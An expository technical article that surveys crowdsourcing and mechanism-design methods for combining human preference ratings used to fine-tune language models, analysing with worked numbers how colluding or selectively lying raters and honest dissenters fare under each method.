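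Random assignment stops liars from choosing which comparisons they judge. If five of 100 raters judge each comparison, two liars will both judge a given comparison only 0.2% of the time. With ten liars, at least two will judge it 8% of the time. Random assignment doesn't lower a dissenter's weight, but it separates like-minded raters as well as conspirators.

### Penalties for unusual voting patterns

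Jagabathula, Subramanian and Venkataraman (2017), in *Identifying Unreliable and Adversarial Workers in Crowdsourced Labeling Tasks*, remove suspicious raters before estimating the labels. On each comparison where raters disagree, their simpler method divides one penalty point equally among the raters who chose A and another among those who chose B. In a 4-to-1 vote, each of the four gets a quarter of a point and the dissenter gets a whole one. The developer then removes the raters with the highest average penalties. On five real datasets, using their methods to remove up to ten raters improved the accuracy of six ways of combining votes by an average of 9.8%.

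Colluding raters can defeat the simpler method by outnumbering honest raters on the comparisons they target. That method splits one penalty point equally among the raters on each side, so if three colluders oppose two honest raters, each colluder gets a third of a point and each honest rater gets half. A second method gives each side's whole point to one rater, spreading the points as evenly as possible across raters, and then totals each rater's points. Suppose three colluders attack 30 comparisons, each of which also has two honest raters who judge no other comparisons. The colluders get ten points each, while no honest rater needs to get more than one.

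Neither method is guaranteed to tolerate any fixed share of dishonest raters. Jagabathula and colleagues assume an honest majority, and the damage colluders can do depends on who judged which comparisons. They also prove that k well-informed adversaries can make themselves indistinguishable from k honest raters, even if the honest raters never err. On some comparisons, no method that relies on votes alone can then do better than guessing.

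Honest dissenters do badly under both methods. Where the truth is subjective, Jagabathula and colleagues define it as the population's majority opinion. Suppose the seven majority raters and the three minority raters all report their preferences perfectly, and the two groups disagree on 40 comparisons. The second method gives each minority rater about 13 penalty points and each majority rater about 6, so it removes the minority raters first.

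### How many dishonest raters can a crowd contain?

Kleindessner and Awasthi (2018), in *Crowdsourcing with Arbitrary Adversaries*, prove that a developer can recover raters' error rates when almost half of the raters are dishonest and collude perfectly. For this to hold, at least n/2 + 2 of the n raters must follow the one-coin model and do better than chance. A crowd of 100 can therefore include 48 dishonest raters, but a crowd of 11 can include only three, so the guarantee doesn't cover the earlier example in which four colluders among 11 raters took control of EM.

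Kleindessner and Awasthi's method starts from agreement rates, like the three-rater equations, but adds an unknown covariance for each pair of raters to allow for shared mistakes. It looks for a solution in which at least n/2 + 2 raters have no covariance with any other rater. Any two groups of that size have at least four members in common, enough for the three-rater equations to determine a single answer. When only half of the raters are honest, Kleindessner and Awasthi construct a case in which two solutions fit equally well but identify different halves as accurate.

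The guarantee requires a lot of data. The error bound shrinks with the eighth root of the number of comparisons each pair of raters shares, so halving the bound takes 256 times as many shared comparisons.

In the seven-and-three example, the majority is just large enough to meet the requirement. The method would estimate accuracies of 0.9 for the majority and 0.58 for the minority, as Dawid–Skene does. One version of the final vote then ignores raters whose errors are correlated with anyone else's, which excludes the minority. Another weights each rater by 2p − 1, where p is the estimated accuracy, and leaves the minority with 8% of the total weight.

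*Adversarial Crowdsourcing Through Robust Rank-One Matrix Completion* (Ma and Olshevsky, 2020) covers crowds in which few pairs of raters share comparisons. As in the three-rater equations, a pair's agreement rate gives the product of their values of 2p − 1, so dividing by one rater's value gives an estimate of the other's. Each rater therefore has a separate estimate from every partner, meaning every rater with whom they share comparisons. The algorithm discards the F highest and F lowest estimates for each rater, averages the rest and repeats, where F is the largest number of dishonest partners that any rater is assumed to have.

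If a developer assigns pairs of raters at random, Ma and Olshevsky's algorithm can tolerate a dishonest share of about 1/(2 ln ln n) in a crowd of n raters. This share falls towards zero as the crowd grows, but so slowly that it is still 16% for 10 billion raters. Ma and Olshevsky also added dishonest raters to 17 real datasets, and their algorithm did best on 16 of them. On several large datasets, it still worked when about half of the raters were dishonest. Without the added raters, other methods were more accurate on some of the datasets.

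Discarding extreme estimates also discards the evidence that a minority shares a taste. In the seven-and-three example, comparing a minority rater with each majority rater gives an estimate of 0.16 for 2p − 1. Comparing the same rater with each of the other two minority raters gives 4, because those two agree with the rater far more often than their own low estimates predict. The algorithm discards both estimates of 4 as extreme and gives the rater an accuracy of 0.58.

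When most raters may be dishonest, their ratings alone can't show who is honest. If a third of the raters are honest, another third could imitate their pattern of ratings but attach it to the wrong outputs, and no calculation could tell which group was honest. Steinhardt and colleagues solve this problem by having the developer rate a small random sample of outputs. If at least a share α of the raters are honest, they form a large group with similar ratings, and there can be at most 1/α separate groups of that size. In outline, the developer compares each group's ratings with the sample and keeps the group that matches best. This method can tolerate any dishonest share below 100%, as long as the developer can put a lower limit on the honest share.

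The method selects the best outputs from a collection, so it would need some changes to work with comparisons. The number of ratings required from each rater grows in proportion to 1/(βα³ε⁴), where α is the share of raters who are honest, β is the share of outputs to select, and ε is the acceptable loss in their average quality, on a scale from 0 to 1. If α and β are both 0.5 and ε is 0.1, this expression equals 160,000, before multiplying by an unstated constant. The corresponding figure for the developer's own ratings is about 740. Steinhardt and colleagues say the number required from each rater is probably higher than necessary.

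Raters can also lie selectively without exceeding an acceptable loss of 0.1. If 5% of the outputs concern the company and liars get all of them into the selected half, these outputs make up a tenth of the selection. Average quality then falls by at most 0.1, which the guarantee allows.

In this method, a "reliable" rater is roughly one who agrees with the developer. A minority that shares the developer's taste can therefore outweigh everyone else, and a careful rater with different taste can lose all influence.

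Guo and Kong show that, for a single question, a trimmed average minimizes the worst-case loss when the loss is the absolute error. The rule drops the k highest and k lowest reports and averages the rest, where k is the largest possible number of adversaries. This holds only if adversaries are a small enough share of the group. With ten votes and k = 3, the rule turns a 7-to-3 vote into a 4-to-0 vote, removing all three dissenting votes even if they are honest.

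### Weights that reward honest forecasts

*Online Prediction with Selfish Experts* (Roughgarden and Schrijvers, 2017) considers forecasters who care about their own influence. For example, a weather forecaster might overstate the chance of rain to raise a combined forecast. Freeman, Pennock and colleagues (2020) studied the same problem in *No-Regret and Incentive-Compatible Online Learning*.

*Online Learning from Strategic Human Feedback in LLM Fine-Tuning* applies this idea to raters. In each round, which might last a week, raters report the probability that A is better than B, and the developer trains the language model on a weighted average of the reports. The developer later learns from customers' experience which output was actually preferred, and records 1 for A or 0 for B. Each rater's weight then changes as follows:

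new weight = old weight × (1 − α × average of (report − outcome)²)

Here α is a step size that controls how quickly weights fall. Suppose a rater believes that A has a 0.7 chance of being preferred and reports x. The expected squared error is

0.7(1 − x)² + 0.3x² = 0.21 + (x − 0.7)²

A scoring rule is proper if honest reports have the best expected score. Under squared error, which is proper, a rater who believes an outcome has probability 0.7 expects a penalty of 0.21 for reporting 0.7 and 0.30 for exaggerating to 1. Absolute error isn't proper, because the expected penalty is 0.42 for the honest report and 0.30 for the exaggerated one.

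The paper also limits the regret, which is the total squared error of the combined forecast minus that of the best single rater. With N raters and T rounds, the regret is at most

3√(T ln N / 2)

The average regret per round therefore approaches zero, but slowly. With five raters and 100 rounds, the bound is 0.27 per round. This guarantee is very weak, since always forecasting 0.5 gives an error of only 0.25. Reducing the bound to 0.027 takes 10,000 rounds, or about 190 years of weekly updates.

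In a simulation with five raters and 100 rounds of 50 comparisons, the weights ended up ranked by the raters' accuracy. With 100 raters, the rule's average regret fell as the number of rounds increased, while the average regret from using a plain average or the median report stayed well above zero. The prompts came from a real dataset of Reddit posts, but the raters' preferences and the outcomes were random numbers. The simulation therefore supports the arithmetic but doesn't show how people would respond to the rule.

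The proof that honesty is best assumes that raters want the largest possible weight, but their influence depends on their share of the total weight. Suppose two raters have equal weights, α is 0.4, and one of them always reports 1. If the other believes 0.7, reporting about 0.67 gives the highest expected share in the next round. This is because low reports do best when the outcome is 0, which is also when the rival loses weight and any given weight becomes a larger share of the total. The distortion is small and shrinks as α decreases.

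A more serious problem is that raters may want to use their weight to influence the outcome. Suppose a rater thinks the output favouring the company has a 30% chance of being preferred but reports 100%. This adds 0.49 to the expected error on that comparison, but less than 0.01 to the average over 50 comparisons. With α = 0.12, which the paper recommends for five raters and 100 rounds, one such lie in every round reduces the rater's final weight by only about 11%. Someone who cares enough about the company might accept that loss.

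The effect on an honest dissenter depends on what the rater reports. The paper treats a rater's preference as the rater's belief about the outcome, but the two can differ. Suppose 70% of customers prefer A on every contested comparison. A majority rater who reports 1 has an average error of 0.30, and a minority rater who reports 0 has an average error of 0.70. If the groups differ on 40% of comparisons and everyone correctly predicts the rest, after 100 rounds each minority rater has about 9% of a majority rater's weight. A dissenter can avoid this loss of weight by reporting 0.7, but that report doesn't show what the dissenter prefers.

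### Why the proof doesn't apply to Dawid–Skene

Squared error rewards honesty only if the rater's report can't change the outcome used to score it. Dawid–Skene uses no outside outcome, so it scores raters against labels it infers from their own votes.

A simplified version shows what goes wrong. Suppose a developer replaces the customers' verdict with the weighted average of all the reports. Let s be a rater's share of the total weight, x the rater's report and m the weighted average of everyone else's reports. The rater's squared error is then

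(x − sx − (1 − s)m)² = (1 − s)²(x − m)²

The penalty is zero when a rater's report, x, equals the weighted average of the others' reports, m, whatever the rater believes. When m is uncertain, the best report is its expected value. Suppose a rater with a tenth of the weight is 90% sure that B is better, but correctly expects the others to report 0.8 for A. An honest report of 0.1 for A has a penalty of 0.40, and reporting 0.8 has none. The formula also penalizes influential raters less for their mistakes, since a rater with half of the weight receives only a quarter of the penalty that a rater with almost no weight would receive for the same disagreement.

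Dawid–Skene compares raters' answers with posterior labels instead of an average, but the incentive is similar. Raters can best raise their estimated accuracy by giving the answer they expect to have the highest posterior probability. Those who share the common view can do this while reporting their true preferences, but dissenters have to hide theirs.

### Paying for agreement or consistency

Peer prediction is a family of payment rules meant to reward honesty when there is no answer key. *How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2013 paper by Dasgupta and Ghosh among earlier work on paying raters by comparing their answers. The basic idea is to score a rater by how often they agree with a peer on the same comparison, minus the agreement expected from habit alone. The developer estimates that habitual agreement by checking how often the rater's answer on a second comparison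 matches the peer's answer on a third.

The table shows average scores when all raters use the same strategy, each output is equally likely to appear on the left or the right, and an answer is the side the rater picks.

| Strategy | Agreement on the same comparison | Agreement across different comparisons | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest, with shared preferences and 90% accuracy | 82% | 50% | 0.32 |
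| Always pick the left output | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| Always pick the longer output | 100% | 50% | 0.50 |

A rater who always picks the left output earns nothing, although Dawid–Skene could estimate that rater to be perfectly accurate. If everyone else is honest and a rater has only their own judgement to go on, honesty earns the most. But raters can earn more if they all follow a rule such as "pick the longer one", which requires no careful reading.

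A version called correlated agreement handles more than two possible answers. It rewards pairs of answers that occur together more often than they would by chance. For example, "A is slightly better" from one rater could count as agreeing with "A is much better" from another.

Peer prediction still favours the majority. In the seven-and-three example, a minority rater paired with a random peer scores 0.12 on average, compared with 0.23 for a majority rater. A minority rater who can predict the majority's preferences can raise their average score to 0.26 by reporting those instead, so honesty is not their best strategy.

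Liu and colleagues recommend checking raters for self-consistency instead of comparing them with experts. They argue that expert checks work poorly for preferences because different raters can legitimately prefer different outputs. In their model, a rater either judges a comparison carefully or picks at random, and the developer bases their pay on measured care.

Liu and colleagues compare two kinds of contract with an ideal in which the developer can observe raters' care directly. One pays a bonus for reaching a threshold, and the other pays in proportion to measured quality. If the developer checks n answers, the loss relative to the ideal shrinks roughly as 1/√(n log n) under the threshold contract and as 1/n under the proportional one. Checking 100 times as many answers therefore cuts the loss to a little under a tenth with a threshold bonus, but to a hundredth with proportional pay.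 They prove that no other contract can improve on the 1/n rate.

Paying raters for self-consistency is much fairer to dissenters. In the seven-and-three example, minority and majority raters repeat their own answers equally often, so they would earn the same. But a rater who always lies about the company is consistent too. The contracts deal with raters who want to save effort but offer little protection against those who want to change the model.

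### Rules that don't reward lying

*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* assumes that raters care about what the final model does. It calls a training method strategyproof if no rater can expect misreporting to produce a model they like better, whatever the other raters do.

The paper uses a small example to show why a method that maximises average satisfaction isn't strategyproof. Output a scores ½ on each of two qualities, while output b scores ¾ on the first and 0 on the second. One rater cares only about the first quality and the other only about the second. If both are honest, the method picks a, which is worth ½ to each of them. If the first rater instead pretends to dislike the second quality as much as the other rater likes it, their reports on that quality cancel out and the method picks b, which is worth ¾ to the first rater and nothing to the second. In the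 worst case, one strategic rater can make the result almost worthless to the group.

Complete protection against such lies can greatly reduce raters' average satisfaction. The paper uses the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, a result about voting, to show that any strategyproof method must in effect follow one fixed rater or choose between the same two options every time. With k raters, the average satisfaction it achieves can be as low as 1/k of the best possible, or 10% for ten raters. This is a worst case over all possible preferences, so the loss would be smaller when raters mostly agree.

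To avoid this drawback, the paper proposes a method that needs stronger assumptions and leaves raters a small incentive to lie. Each rater's reward must be a weighted sum of known features, such as brevity or praise for a company, and each feature must be adjustable without affecting the others. The method estimates every rater's feature weights and takes the median for each feature. It then chooses the model that does best under the most pessimistic medians consistent with the data.

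Suppose five raters give brevity weights of −0.2, 0.1, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.9. The average and the median are both 0.3. If the last rater exaggerates and reports 5, the average rises to 1.12 but the median doesn't change. A selective liar who praises the company would also have difficulty moving the median, provided that praise for the company is one of the features.

*Online Learning from Strategic Human Feedback in LLM Fine-Tuning* reaches the opposite conclusion about medians because it assumes a different motive. Its raters want their own report to be selected, so they all converge on the number they expect to be the median. A rater who only wants a better model has no reason to do that.

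The remaining gain from lying shrinks in proportion to √(d/n), where d is the number of features and n is the number of comparisons per rater. The limit on the group's loss has two parts, which grow with √(d/k) and k√(d/n), where k is the number of raters. Adding raters reduces the first part but increases the second. To keep the second part constant while doubling the number of raters, a developer needs four times as many comparisons from each, or eight times as many in total. With MultiPref's 227 raters and 184 comparisons each, k√(d/n) is about 17 even for a single feature, before constants, so the guarantee is probably meaningless for such a dataset.

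The median also ignores how strongly people feel. If seven raters give a feature a weight of 0.1 and three give it −0.9, the median is 0.1 and the average is −0.2. The method therefore increases the feature even though the group as a whole would be more satisfied without it. Adding raters in the same proportions doesn't close this gap, so the paper's proof that the loss disappears in large groups can't apply to a population divided this way.

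A dissenter in that group of three is still outvoted on every feature where the groups want opposite things. But the median counts every rater equally, and disagreeing on one feature doesn't reduce a rater's influence on the others. Dissenters therefore have little to gain by pretending to agree, and a developer can still use their honest votes to train a separate reward model.
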